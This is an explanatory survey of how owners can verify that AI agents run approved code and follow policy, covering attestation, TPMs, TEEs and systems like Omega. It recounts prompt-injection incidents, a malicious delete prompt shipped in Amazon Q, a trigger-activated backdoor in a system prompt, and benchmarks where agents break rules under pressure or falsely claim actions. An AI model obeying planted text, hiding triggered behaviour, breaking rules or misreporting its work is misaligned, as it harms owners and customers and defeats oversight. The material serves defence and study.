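# Verifying that software agents run their intended code and follow their owners' policy

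## What an owner needs to confirm about an agent

A software agent is a program that chooses its own actions while carrying out a task for its owner, who may be a person or an organisation. Early agents, such as shopping bots and network monitors, mostly followed fixed rules. In an AI agent, a language model chooses the actions. It reads a request and any relevant material, then writes a tool call, which is a request to an outside function, for example to pay a refund or send an email. The ordinary program around the model, called the harness, builds the text that the model reads (the prompt), stores its memory between steps and carries out the tool calls. The owner's rules for the agent, written in ordinary or formal language, are the stated policy. Since nobody approves each step, the owner needs other evidence that the agent follows the policy.

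Take a shop whose AI agent handles refunds. It reads customers' messages, looks up orders and can call a payment function. The shop's policy has three rules:

- R1: refunds go only to the card that paid.
- R2: refunds above 200 euros in total on one order need a manager's approval.
- R3: customer records do not leave the shop's systems.

Checking R1 only requires comparing two card numbers. R2 depends on history, because a refund of 150 euros is fine on its own but breaks the rule if the agent has already paid back 100 on the same order. R3 covers every channel out of the shop, including the payment function and an email or a reply to the wrong customer. The benchmark τ²-bench, which *PolicyGuide* (2026) uses, has a similar set-up. It gives a model a written customer-service policy and tools that can change a shop's data, and includes both requests the agent must carry out and requests it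 must refuse.

### Integrity and adherence

The shop needs to confirm the agent's integrity, meaning that it is still the software the shop approved, and its adherence, meaning that its actions follow R1, R2 and R3. Either can hold without the other.

In July 2025 the security firm Noma Security reported a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the flaw could have let an attacker extract customer data from a company's sales database, which R3 forbids. The attacker did not need to alter the agent, only to get it to read text the attacker had supplied. Salesforce has since patched the flaw, but another firm found a similar one in Agentforce and in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with a machine-written summary.

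In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material that the agent will read, and the model follows it as an instruction. A customer might write in a complaint to the refund agent, for example, that the refund should go to a different card. Database software had a related weakness for years, which programmers fixed by keeping commands and data strictly apart. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argued that this fix is not available for language models, because a model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far and has no separate place for commands. He expected that developers could reduce the risk but perhaps never remove it. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, describe an agent that an attacker hijacks mid-session. Its access token still has a valid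 signature, the model is still the registered one, and every cryptographic check passes, which is why people dispute how useful such checks are for AI agents.

An agent can also break its rules without an attacker. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models in seven simulated organisations, on 97 scenarios in which the agent could finish the job only by breaking a rule. When the rule was in an internal document, such as a finance procedure requiring two signatures on a payment, the models broke it in 32.2% of runs. When the user stated the same rule in the request, they broke it in 4.7%. Telling the agent to keep going until the work was done raised these figures to 43.6% and 8.5%. Ignorance of the rule does not explain the document-rule violations under that pressure, because in 98.3% of them the rule was in the agent's context before it first used a work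 tool. Violation rates for document rules under pressure ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. Because the scenarios force a conflict, the figures do not estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. Still, an owner who keeps R2 only in a staff handbook should expect agents to break it more often than if the request stated it.

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 current models on 41 business tasks in a commercial simulator of company systems. One task comes close to R2. The handbook requires Finance to record its approval of a refund, the user claims that Finance approved it on a call, and the agent should not confirm the refund to the customer. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 40% contained a violation, and the rate was 22 to 24% even for the four best models. The largest group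 of violations, 290 runs, was false claims about actions or records, which none of the shop's three rules covers. Only 13 runs involved a model doing or attempting something that a policy it had read forbade. In 249 runs, a model sent sensitive data to the wrong audience, which bears on R3.

A correct result also does not show that the agent followed the rules. *CXBench* (2026), a set of 120 customer-service test tasks, gives the example of an agent that processes a return without the customer's explicit confirmation but leaves the database exactly as it should be. Likewise, the refund agent breaks R2 if it pays 300 euros before the manager approves, even if the manager would have agreed.

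An agent can also follow its owner's policy while running the wrong code, which is adherence without integrity. Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant for the editor Visual Studio Code, may have done so in July 2025. An attacker used a badly restricted access token to add code to it, and Amazon released the result as version 1.84.0 on 17 July and replaced it a week later. According to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*, the addition was a prompt to delete system and cloud resources. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that the code contained a syntax error, never ran and changed nothing for customers, which some researchers dispute. If Amazon is right, its users had an assistant that did nothing wrong but was not the software Amazon meant to ship. Comparing an installed copy with the official release would have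 shown no difference, because the official release contained the attacker's code, so an "approved" version has to be one that somebody actually reviewed.

An agent's integrity matters to the shop even when the refunds come out right, because an altered agent can pass ordinary tests and still cause harm on other inputs. In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) added a hidden instruction to an agent's system prompt, the standing text that sets out its job. The instruction took effect only when a certain trigger appeared in the input. On the ordinary test tasks, the altered agent made the same decisions as the original every time. On 58 inputs with the trigger, 81% of its outputs were harmful; with two other models the share was 48% and 100%. The paper also gives a bound on what testing can detect. Let ε be the average distance between the output distributions of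 the original and the altered agent over the test inputs, where 0 means they are identical. If a tester looks at N randomly drawn outputs, the probability of raising the alarm is at most Nε higher for the altered agent than for the original. If ε is 0, no number of tests helps. The experiments used small models and synthetic tasks, but the bound does not depend on either. It does assume that the tester draws from the ordinary inputs, and a tester who happened on the trigger would see the change.

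### The parts that can change

"The agent" in these questions is a stack of parts, and different people can change each of them.

| Part | In the refund agent | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers with which the language model computes | The supplier retrains the model or swaps in a cheaper one |
| System prompt | Standing instructions, with R1 to R3 in plain words | Staff reword it; an intruder edits it |
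| Memory | Notes and earlier messages | The agent adds to it as it works; planted text can stay there |
| Harness | The program that builds prompts and carries out calls | An update alters settings or what the model gets to read |
| Tools | Order lookup, payment, email | A supplier alters what a function does under the same name |
| Policy file | R1 to R3 in a form that a program can apply | Someone raises the 200-euro limit |
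| Operating system | The system on which the harness runs | Patches; an intruder with administrator rights |
| Hardware | Processor and memory chips | The cloud company moves the agent; someone tampers with the machine |

The standard way to detect such changes is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for the common SHA-256). The same bytes always give the same string, changing even one byte gives a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches. The hash of software together with its configuration is called its measurement, and the measurement a verifier expects for the approved version is called the reference value. AWS published the SHA-256 hash of version 1.84.0, so customers could use it to recognise the bad release.

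A digital signature gives evidence of who vouches for a file, which a hash alone does not. The signer uses a private key to compute a value from the file's hash, and anyone can check that value with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes. The content may still be false, and the key may have been stolen.

Su and colleagues tested hash checks on an agent. They hashed six parts separately, including the model, the system prompt and the tool descriptions. They then paraphrased the system prompt and, in a separate trial, updated a software library by a patch version. The hash check failed every time, although the agent made the same decisions as before on all 120 test tasks. The check still passed when they changed things they had not hashed. Raising the sampling temperature, which sets how random the model's choice of words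 is, from 0 to 0.7 changed a third of the outputs, and placing a directive in the chat template, the fixed wrapping around each message, changed 77.5% of them. A hash check therefore detects changes to the hashed parts, whether or not they are harmful, and misses changes to anything else.

Three rows of the table (memory, the harness and tools) raise problems that a longer list would not solve. Memory has no fixed reference value, since the agent is supposed to change it. The harness can lose the policy even if its code is unaltered, because a model reads a limited amount of text at a time and the harness decides what that text includes. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) replayed recorded agent runs while reducing that amount, and found that rules placed next to the task could be dropped or weakened, while rules in a protected position survived. That alone did no visible damage,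 as the model proposed no unsafe action in 90 trials. Tools often belong to other companies, and most general defences for AI agents assume that a tool does what its description says, according to the review in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026). A payment function that secretly sent money to another card would break R1 even if the agent were unaltered and perfectly obedient.

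The guarantee the shop wants determines how many of these parts it has to worry about. The trusted computing base is the set of all parts that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. Suppose the shop enforces R2 with a policy gate, a small program between the agent and its tools that refuses calls the policy forbids. Then the trusted computing base for R2 includes the gate, its record of past refunds, the approval system, the operating system and the processor. It does not include the model, provided that no refund can reach the payment function by another route. If the shop relies on the system prompt instead, the base includes the model and everything it reads. Engineers try to keep the base small because somebody has to check every part in it.

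### Who wants proof

The owner distrusts every party that could interfere with the agent, including the cloud company that runs the machines, the model supplier, employees with editing rights, and strangers whose messages the agent reads.

A customer who types a complaint into the refund agent's chat is using someone else's agent and has reason to distrust the shop. The shop might keep conversations it promised to delete, or run an agent that differs from the one its privacy notice describes. The shop's assurances can't rule this out, and the shop may not want to publish its prompt.

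An auditor examines the agent weeks later, perhaps after a bad refund, when the version that issued it may no longer be running. The auditor doesn't trust the shop or whoever kept its logs, since either could have rewritten the record, and so needs evidence that can't be altered without detection.

Sometimes the verifier is another agent. When the refund agent deals with a parcel company's agent, software has to accept or reject the other side's claims immediately, and neither owner has grounds to trust the other's operator. Google's A2A protocol, which agents use to find and contact each other, lets an agent publish a card with its name, skills and login requirements, and the publisher can sign it. Otsuka and colleagues object that such cards are self-declared. The signature ties the card to a key, but no third party confirms which model is behind it or how that model behaves, so a dishonest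 operator can publish any card it likes.

The owner knows which version it approved, but a customer, an auditor or another company's agent has to get the reference value from someone else. If the shop is the only source, they still have to trust the shop.

### The problem before language models

Researchers first posed the problem for the mobile agents of the 1990s. These programs carried their code and data from machine to machine across a network to do tasks such as comparing prices or negotiating a contract, then returned with the result. Every machine on the route could alter the program while running it, and the program could not prevent this. Zwierko and Kotulski's *Security of mobile agents* defines an agent as keeping its integrity if its owner can detect any unauthorised modification. The definition covers the agent's running state as well as its code, and requires only that changes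 be detected, not prevented. A looser wording in the paper also allows a host or platform to do the detecting. The paper surveys techniques including programs that compute in encrypted form and signed logs of the agent's run, but passes over tamper-resistant hardware because it cost too much.

Two things have changed since. In Zwierko and Kotulski's account, authorised changes happened only when the agent moved between machines, whereas an AI agent's memory changes legitimately as it works, and injected text arrives through the same channel as a genuine complaint. Their definition leaves unclear whether that counts as an unauthorised modification. The second change matters more. The owner of a mobile agent could read its code, so, bugs aside, an unaltered agent did what its owner intended. When a language model makes the choices, the shop cannot tell from the software what the agent will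 do with the next complaint, so confirming the agent's integrity no longer confirms its adherence to the shop's policy.

There are now three competing approaches to verifying an agent. Attestation proves which software is running. The machine's hardware signs a report of what the machine has loaded, and a remote verifier compares the report with a reference value. Static verification proves, before execution, that the agent's code or plan cannot violate the policy. The third approach checks each action against the policy, or requires a proof that the action complies, without verifying the agent itself.

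## How attestation proves which software is running

Suppose the shop runs its refund agent on a server rented from a cloud company. If the shop asks the harness whether it is the approved version, an altered harness can answer yes. Sailer, Zhang and colleagues (2004) pointed out in *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture* that the same problem recurs at every level below, because an intruder could also have altered the kernel, which is the core of the operating system, or the firmware that starts the machine. Their solution was to begin with a component that nobody can alter and have each component measure the next one before starting it.

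Supporters of attestation argue that the operator's assurances cannot replace it. The shop learns from a contract only what the cloud company promised, and from a past audit only what the company was running when the auditor came. Security software on the server doesn't protect the shop from the company, because the company controls the hypervisor, the program that divides one computer among many customers' virtual machines. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), whoever controls the hypervisor can read the model's weights and the agent's conversations, whatever protections the application has. Computing on data that stays encrypted would also prevent the company from reading it, but Forough and colleagues put the overhead at two to four orders of magnitude, which is too slow for conversations with a large model.

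They favour the trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and can attest to what was loaded. They cite a 2025 industry survey of more than 600 IT leaders, in which 18% of organisations had this hardware in production and 57% were piloting or testing it.

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes attestation for public agencies that use a language model to help score research proposals. An auditor could check which model and scoring rules the agency used without seeing either. Bicakci states that this would not show that the model scored a proposal well. Likewise, attestation gives the shop evidence of the agent's integrity but not of its adherence.

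### Measured boot

The component that nobody can alter is the hardware root of trust. On a typical server it consists of start-up code that software cannot overwrite and a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate chip that holds signing keys and some protected registers. Each register holds one hash value. Restarting the machine resets it to a fixed starting value, here zero, and the only other way to change it is an operation named "extend":

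new = H(old ‖ H(component))

When the machine starts, the protected code hashes the bootloader (the program that loads the operating system), extends the register with the result, and only then runs the bootloader. The bootloader does the same for the kernel, and the kernel for the harness. If m1, m2 and m3 are the hashes of these three components, the register ends up holding H(H(H(0 ‖ m1) ‖ m2) ‖ m3), where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end.

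A toy hash makes this easy to follow by hand. Each component is a four-digit number, and H(x) is the remainder after dividing x by 97, written with two digits. The last column repeats the calculation with the bootloader changed from 4127 to 4128.

| Component | Its hash | Register after loading it | Register if the bootloader is 4128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 00 | 00 |
| Bootloader, 4127 | 53 | H(0053) = 53 | H(0054) = 54 |
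| Kernel, 5830 | 10 | H(5310) = 72 | H(5410) = 75 |
| Harness, 2961 | 51 | H(7251) = 73 | H(7551) = 82 |

The final value is 82 instead of 73, although the kernel and the harness are the same as before. The value also depends on the loading order, so loading the harness before the kernel would give 58.

The toy hash would be useless in practice, because an intruder who found the register at 82 could extend it with 21 and get back to 73 (8221 divided by 97 leaves 73). Nobody knows a practical way to find such a number with SHA-256. Each component's hash is in the register before the component runs, so a malicious bootloader can give false hashes for everything it loads afterwards but cannot remove its own.

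A verifier cannot tell from the final value alone which component changed, so the kernel that Sailer and colleagues modified also keeps an ordered list of the individual measurements. If an intruder edits the list, the chain recomputed from it no longer matches the register. The lists were short enough to check. A workstation used for writing, programming and browsing accumulated no more than 500 entries, and a typical web server about 250.

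Measured boot records a measurement of each component, whereas secure boot refuses to start a component that fails a check. Sailer and colleagues chose to record because the remote parties who will judge the machine have different requirements, and no single start-up rule could satisfy them all. As a result, a compromised machine keeps running until somebody asks for its measurements and acts on them.

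### The signed report

In the protocol of Sailer and colleagues, the verifier and the machine exchange two messages:

1. The verifier picks an unpredictable number, the nonce, and sends it to the machine.
2. The TPM signs the register value together with the nonce, using a private key that never leaves the chip unprotected.
3. The machine returns this signed report and the full list of measurements.
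4. The verifier checks the certificate for the TPM's key, in which a trusted party confirms that the key belongs to the TPM in that particular machine.
5. The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the report contains the nonce it sent.
6. The verifier recomputes the chain from the list and compares the result with the signed register value.
7. The verifier compares each measurement on the list with its reference values.

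The certificate stops a corrupted machine from passing off a clean machine's report as its own. The nonce stops it from replaying a report made before it was corrupted, and recomputing the hash chain reveals any edits to the list. With a trusted execution environment (TEE), a chain of certificates links the key in the processor to the chip maker's root key, which the verifier already has.

A measurement that matches no reference value may come from malware or from a recent patch, so the verifier needs a rule for such cases. Sailer and colleagues expected that distrusting one measurement would usually mean distrusting the whole machine, unless something on the machine isolated the measured program.

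A correct nonce proves that the TPM signed the report after the verifier chose the number, but the machine may change a moment later. Even if the shop attests the server before and after a refund, this doesn't fully solve the problem. An intruder could take over after the first check, tamper with the refund and restart the machine, so that the second report is also clean. Sailer and colleagues prevent this with a counter in the TPM that can only go up. The firmware raises it at every start, and the kernel adds its value to the list. If the second list begins with the entire first list, the machine did not restart in between, and the second list includes every program that ran during the refund.

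### Who plays which part

Different organisations often do these jobs, and Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues gave them common names in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published the document in January 2023 as RFC 9334. It is informational, so it offers a shared vocabulary and architecture but is not a standard. If a customer wants to check the refund agent before typing in a complaint, the roles might be divided as follows.

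| Role | Job | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The server running the agent |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can measure and sign reliably | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | Whoever built or reviewed the approved version |
| Verifier | Judges the evidence and issues a result | An independent checking service |
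| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The customer's app |

One organisation can hold several roles, as when the shop checks its own agent. The result can reach the relying party in two ways. In the passport model, the server gets a signed result from the verifier and shows it to any customer who asks. In the background-check model, the customer's app receives the raw evidence and forwards it to the verifier. This can be a privacy problem because the evidence can include details that would help an attacker, such as an outdated firmware version. A shop that doesn't want to share those details with every customer's app may prefer the passport model.

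Birkholz and colleagues warn against granting access based on a good attestation result alone. A company may want to allow only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. Similarly, a fraudster who obtained the shop's agent software could run an exact copy on genuine hardware and produce the correct measurements. The customer therefore also needs evidence of who operates the server, such as a certificate for the shop's web address that belongs to the same connection as the report.

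Reference values are the least settled part of attestation. The RFC defines them loosely enough to allow ranges and sets as well as exact matches, and it leaves data formats to other documents. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common format for publishing reference values and endorsements, was still a draft early this year.

### What different hardware measures

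A TPM by itself doesn't isolate software, so an administrator on the server can still read or alter the harness's memory after it loads. Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are TEEs, which combine measurement with isolation. They differ mainly in how much they put inside the protected area.

SGX protects an enclave, which is a part of one program's memory. As the operating system loads the enclave, the processor hashes its initial contents and layout into a measurement. The report also identifies the key the developer used to sign the enclave. The operating system is outside the enclave, so the measurement doesn't cover it, and the verifier doesn't have to trust it with the enclave's secrets. TDX and SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, from the cloud company's hypervisor. The protected machine includes its own operating system. In both, the processor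 measures the machine's initial memory contents. TDX also has a few registers that software inside the machine can extend later, as with a TPM. SEV-SNP has no such registers, so the software has to record later events another way, such as in a TPM emulated in software.

| Mechanism | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| TPM | Whatever the start-up chain and kernel feed it, potentially every program on the machine | Changes to memory after loading; any program that nobody measured; no protection from the administrator |
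| SGX enclave | The initial contents of one protected part of a program | The rest of the program, the operating system, and data that arrives later |
| TDX virtual machine | The initial memory of the virtual machine, plus later events that its software chooses to record | Programs and files loaded later without being recorded |
| SEV-SNP virtual machine | The initial memory of the virtual machine | Everything loaded later, unless software inside measures it |

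Forough and colleagues describe SGX as having the narrowest boundary and the virtual machines as better suited to moving a complete agent service without redesigning it. The virtual machines have a larger trusted computing base, which includes their own operating systems, so a flaw there matters too. Neither SGX nor a virtual machine automatically covers the graphics processor (GPU) on which a large model usually runs. If the GPU has no protection of its own, such as the confidential mode of Nvidia's H100, the weights and the text the model is working on leave the protected area. Every mechanism in the table also depends on a signing key in the hardware staying secret, and researchers have extracted such keys from real processors.

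All of these measurements describe software as it was when it loaded. Sassu, Ramunno and Lioy (2014), in *Practical Assessment of Biba Integrity for TCG-enabled Platforms*, note that this shows a process was working correctly at that moment, not that it kept working correctly afterward. Engineers can extend the coverage somewhat, for example by having the measured kernel refuse any disk whose hash differs from an expected one. That works for program files and the policy file, because their correct contents are known in advance. It doesn't work for data that is supposed to change, such as the refund agent's memory or, in an example from Sailer and colleagues, a bookshop's order database.

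### Releasing secrets only to approved software

An attestation report provides protection only if someone acts on it. One effective way is to withhold a secret from any software that fails the check. For example, the shop's payment provider could release the credential for issuing refunds only after the agent's server presents a report with the approved measurements. An intruder could still alter the harness, but after the next restart the altered version could not get the credential it needs to issue refunds.

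Confidential AI's vendor post *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes how a company can license a costly model without letting customers copy it. The company encrypts the weights and sends them to the customer, and gives the decryption key to a key broker, a service that runs in a confidential virtual machine. The customer's server starts the approved program and sends the broker an attestation. The broker releases the key only if the program and its settings match the company's policy, and the server then decrypts the weights in protected memory.

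The secret must reach the same program that the report describes. Otherwise an attacker could have an approved program produce the report and then collect the secret with another program. Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004), in *Semantic Remote Attestation*, therefore require that attestation leave the two sides with a shared secret. Commonly, the approved program creates a fresh key pair inside the TEE and puts a hash of the public key in a report field available for such data. The broker then encrypts the secret with that public key, so only the program holding the private key can read it.

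The measurement must also be as specific as the permission it controls. Confidential AI runs its customers' programs on Kubernetes, a system that distributes programs over many machines. Several programs share one confidential virtual machine and start after it launches, so the launch measurement covers the software that starts them but not the programs themselves. Different programs on the same machine therefore present the same report. If the company had relied on launch measurements alone, any program on an approved machine could have fetched another program's secrets. It had to establish each program's identity separately, without trusting Kubernetes' central control software, which it treats as hostile. Similarly, if a shop ran its refund agent and a newsletter tool on one confidential virtual machine and relied only on the launch measurement, the newsletter tool could fetch the refund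 agent's payment credential.

### What a hash does not tell the verifier

Haldar and colleagues raised the main objection to attestation early on. They argued that a remote party wants to know how a program will behave, but a signed hash only identifies the program. Someone who learns that a remote machine runs a particular version of an email program still has to trust the vendor's claim that this version follows a security policy. An attested program can contain bugs or be malicious from the start.

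The lists of reference values were expected to become unmanageable. If a program has ten independent patches and users may install any combination, there are 2^10, or 1,024, legitimate versions, and more if the order of installation changes the result. The verifier's list would always lag behind, and users might put off security patches to keep passing the check. Critics of trusted computing also feared that companies would accept only certain programs and so lock customers in to them.

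Sailer and colleagues had assumed that measuring code is enough to describe its behaviour. That is reasonable for a verifier who has studied the code, but much less so for one who has only a hash and a vendor's name. The replies to Haldar's objection propose different ways to attest something closer to behaviour.

Haldar and colleagues proposed *semantic remote attestation*, which relies on the virtual machine that executes programs written in a language such as Java (not the kind that a hypervisor manages). Because this virtual machine fully controls the program, it can analyse the code, monitor it as it runs, and report the results to a distant party. That party then needs hashes only for the virtual machine, its standard libraries and the software beneath, rather than for each program.

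In the first prototype, a server sent a small checking program to computers in a file-sharing network. Peers trusted each other's messages, so an attacker could flood a victim with traffic by falsely announcing that the victim had a popular file. The checker verified that each outgoing message gave the computer's own address and that any file offered existed on that computer. Sending 5,000 messages and receiving the replies took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds with or without the checker. In the second prototype, a server that hands out work in a search for large prime numbers tested the speed and numerical accuracy of each volunteer's machine, so it did not have to require a particular client program.

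The prototypes show that the idea works for properties that can be stated precisely and tested with little overhead. They don't implement the full scheme, because the researchers had no trusted hardware and the chain of certificates started in the operating system. The researchers also conceded that few existing analyses addressed what a remote server needs to verify. The refund agent could use the same approach for R1, with an attested checker that compares the card in each payment call with the card used for the purchase, whichever model is in use. The shop would then rely on a check of each action, and attestation would show that the check is in place. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to AI agents on supercomputers, using signed evidence of what an agent does on the machine instead of a hash of its code.

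In *PRIMA*, Jaeger, Sailer and Shankar (2006) observed that load-time measurement can fail a machine because of an unknown script that has no effect on the application in question, and pass a machine whose customer database an intruder has altered. Their system, also called PRIMA, keeps the hashes of the 2004 system and adds a measurement of the operating system's access-control policy, which sets out which programs may read and write what. The verifier uses this policy to draw a graph with an arrow from one program to another if the second can read something the first can change. The verifier then needs hashes only for the trusted programs, and every arrow into one of them has to come from another trusted program or pass through a filter that rejects or cleans untrusted input. A bank can then accept a customer's banking program without knowing what games are on the same computer, provided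 that the policy keeps them apart.

PRIMA depends on the filter, so the verifier, or someone it trusts, has to judge from the code whether the filter works. This is feasible for a server that accepts only well-formed requests in a fixed order. But the refund agent reads free text from strangers, and if David C is right that language models have no separate place for commands, no filter can be relied on to remove every planted instruction. A PRIMA verifier would have to reject the agent or accept a filter it knows to be unreliable. PRIMA is still useful for showing that customers' text can reach the policy gate only as a well-formed payment request.

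In *property attestation*, an evaluator examines a software version and certifies that it has some property, such as keeping customer records encrypted. The verifier accepts any version with a valid certificate. Sailer and colleagues had already suggested that trusted third parties could sign measurements in this way. Later protocols let a machine prove that its configuration has a certificate without disclosing which configuration it is. The shop could then satisfy customers without publishing its prompt, and customers' apps would not be tied to one vendor's product. Somebody must still establish that the version has the property, issue a new certificate after each relevant change, and withdraw certificates when a flaw is found.

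Frequent change is a problem for all of these replies. Xu and colleagues argued in *DR@FT* that methods based on behaviour or information flow, as well as the older hash lists, work poorly on systems whose state keeps changing as policies are updated and packages installed. An AI agent changes at least as often as those systems if staff reword its prompt every week and the supplier replaces its model every few months.

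## Attesting a whole AI agent

The parts of an AI agent change at different speeds. The shop might keep the same operating system for months, reword the refund agent's prompt every week and receive a new complaint every few minutes. A verifier who wants evidence about the whole agent needs measurements of all these parts. But a model file can be many gigabytes, and hashing it again for every refund would make customers wait.

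In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) propose a system called Omega that measures the agent's slow-changing parts once, saves the results and then hashes only what is new. They call this differential attestation.

### Many agents in one protected machine

The simplest design would give each agent its own confidential virtual machine. Bodea and colleagues rejected it for companies with many agents, because each machine takes about 18 seconds to start and AMD's hardware supports only about 500 per server. Programs inside one machine also have equal privileges by default, so a hijacked agent could interfere with the software that supervises it.

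Omega runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine and uses a feature of AMD's SEV-SNP to divide the machine into three levels. Software at a lower level cannot access the memory of a higher one.

- The top level contains the trusted monitor, a program that sets up the levels and emulates a TPM in software.
- The middle level contains the operating system, which controls the disk, the network and the GPU, and the orchestrator, which starts the agents and checks their requests.
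- The bottom level contains the agents and the program that runs the language model. An agent has no network connection of its own and must ask the middle level to send a message or call a tool.

When the machine starts, the processor measures the trusted monitor as part of the initial memory. The firmware and operating system load next, and the software TPM records their measurements. Start-up continues only if these measurements match the reference values stored in the monitor. Because the software TPM sits at the top level, an intruder who took over the middle level could not rewrite its record.

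The language model runs on a GPU, which the processor's report does not cover. Omega therefore gets a separate report from the GPU, an Nvidia H100 in confidential mode, containing the GPU's identity and firmware version. The virtual machine and the GPU then set up an encrypted channel, and the GPU rejects requests that arrive any other way.

To check Omega, a user sends a nonce and receives reports from the GPU and the processor. The processor's report includes the nonce, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of a new public key, which the user needs to encrypt later requests. The user needs to do this only once. When someone first calls an agent, Omega hashes the agent's code, its model, any adapters (small sets of extra weights that customise a model) and the provider's policy, and stores the hashes in protected memory. For each later request, it hashes only the user's input, the user's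 policy and the result, and combines these hashes with the stored ones in a new report.

| What Omega attests | Time | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Platform, including the GPU | 8.3 s | Once per user |
| Model | 15.6 s | When an agent first needs it |
| Agent | 1.6 s | When someone first calls it |
| Input and result | about 0.2 s | Every request |

The full sequence takes about 26 seconds, and each later request takes a fifth of a second. In the sample program of Bodea and colleagues, the prompts are part of the agent's code, so rewording one would delay the shop by 1.6 seconds and the model's hash would remain valid. The shop would still have to approve the new wording and give verifiers the new reference value.

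Memory has no reference value, so Omega protects it differently. It writes each saved note to an encrypted log, along with the next value of a counter that can only go up. If the refund agent notes that it already paid back 100 euros on an order, and the cloud company then restores a copy of the memory from before that note, the counter would show that the copy is old. The log does not detect a planted instruction that the agent saved itself, because that is a genuine entry.

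The orchestrator also acts as a policy gate, and the reports cover both the orchestrator and the policy. Bodea and colleagues tested five kinds of attack that planted text in what the agent read, using the open model GPT OSS 120B. The attacks succeeded in 90 to 100% of attempts without the gate and in none with it. However, the researchers wrote the policies with these attacks in mind, and the gate stops one of the five only if the user refuses a request for confirmation. The result therefore shows that the gate enforces a good policy, but it is little evidence of how the gate would handle attacks that the policy's author did not foresee. The planted text also disrupted the agent's work even with the gate. The agent made the correct tool call in 99% of tasks normally, 71% with planted text and no gate, and 81% with planted text and the gate.

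On web tasks, each turn took 36% longer in Omega than in containers, the lightweight packages in which cloud services usually run, and 7% longer than in ordinary virtual machines. Omega was 5 to 20% faster than giving every agent its own confidential virtual machine. These figures exclude the time for computing measurements, and they come from a prototype that lacks the three protected levels and that the researchers ran without the measured start-up. They estimate from the time taken by one switch between levels that the levels would add at most 0.03%. That estimate seems plausible, but the experiments did not test the separation between agents, which much of the security argument depends on.

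The researchers did check the protocol itself, using the Tamarin prover, a program that proves properties of security protocols. They assumed an attacker who can read, alter and drop any message on the network. In simplified notation, the main result is:

accept(r, d) at time t ⇒ run(r, d, c) at some earlier time

Omega's protocol comes with a proof that if the user accepts an answer, a genuine Omega machine computed it for that user's request, using the combination of agent, model, data and policy that the request requires, and the attacker knows neither the request nor the answer. The proof covers a model of the protocol, not Omega's code, and it assumes that the processor's and GPU's own reports are sound.

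Omega also assumes that a component that passes its check will keep behaving as its measurement implies. Bodea and colleagues list model attestation as their defence against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. Attestation would detect a doctored model swapped in for the approved one, but it would not detect a backdoor already present in the supplier's original model, because that model's hash would match the reference value.

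### Proving that a guardrail ran

Omega suits an owner who knows what the agent should consist of. The shop's customer does not know this, and the shop may not want to publish its prompt. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) offers such a customer evidence only about the agent's guardrail, which is software that screens what an agent reads, does or writes, using fixed rules or another model. The researchers were concerned about developers who advertise a guardrail and then skip it or run a weakened version.

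Their method has five steps:

1. The developer publishes a wrapper program f that contains the guardrail g, and starts f in a TEE. The hardware records its measurement, m.
2. The developer loads the private agent into the running wrapper as a secret input. This happens after the measurement, so the agent does not affect m.
3. A user sends an input x. The wrapper runs the agent, applies the guardrail to its inputs, tool calls and outputs, and produces a response r.
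4. The wrapper obtains a signed report containing m and d = Hash(x, r), and returns it with the response.
5. The user checks the signature, measures the published wrapper and compares the result with m, and then hashes x and r and compares the result with d.

The user can check in the public code that the wrapper applies the guardrail before it requests a report. A matching m shows that this code ran, and a matching d ties the report to this question and this answer. If the wrapper's answer was "A refund of 40 euros is on its way" and the shop changed 40 to 50, the hash would no longer match.

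The shop could also reword its prompt every week without changing the expected measurement, because the report contains no measurement of the agent. An honest agent and a malicious one in the same wrapper therefore produce the same m.

Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as its model. They ran it in Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, where users have to trust Amazon's hypervisor to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys. This makes Amazon part of the trusted computing base, whereas Omega treats the cloud provider as an attacker. The model ran outside the enclave, as a service that the wrapper called.

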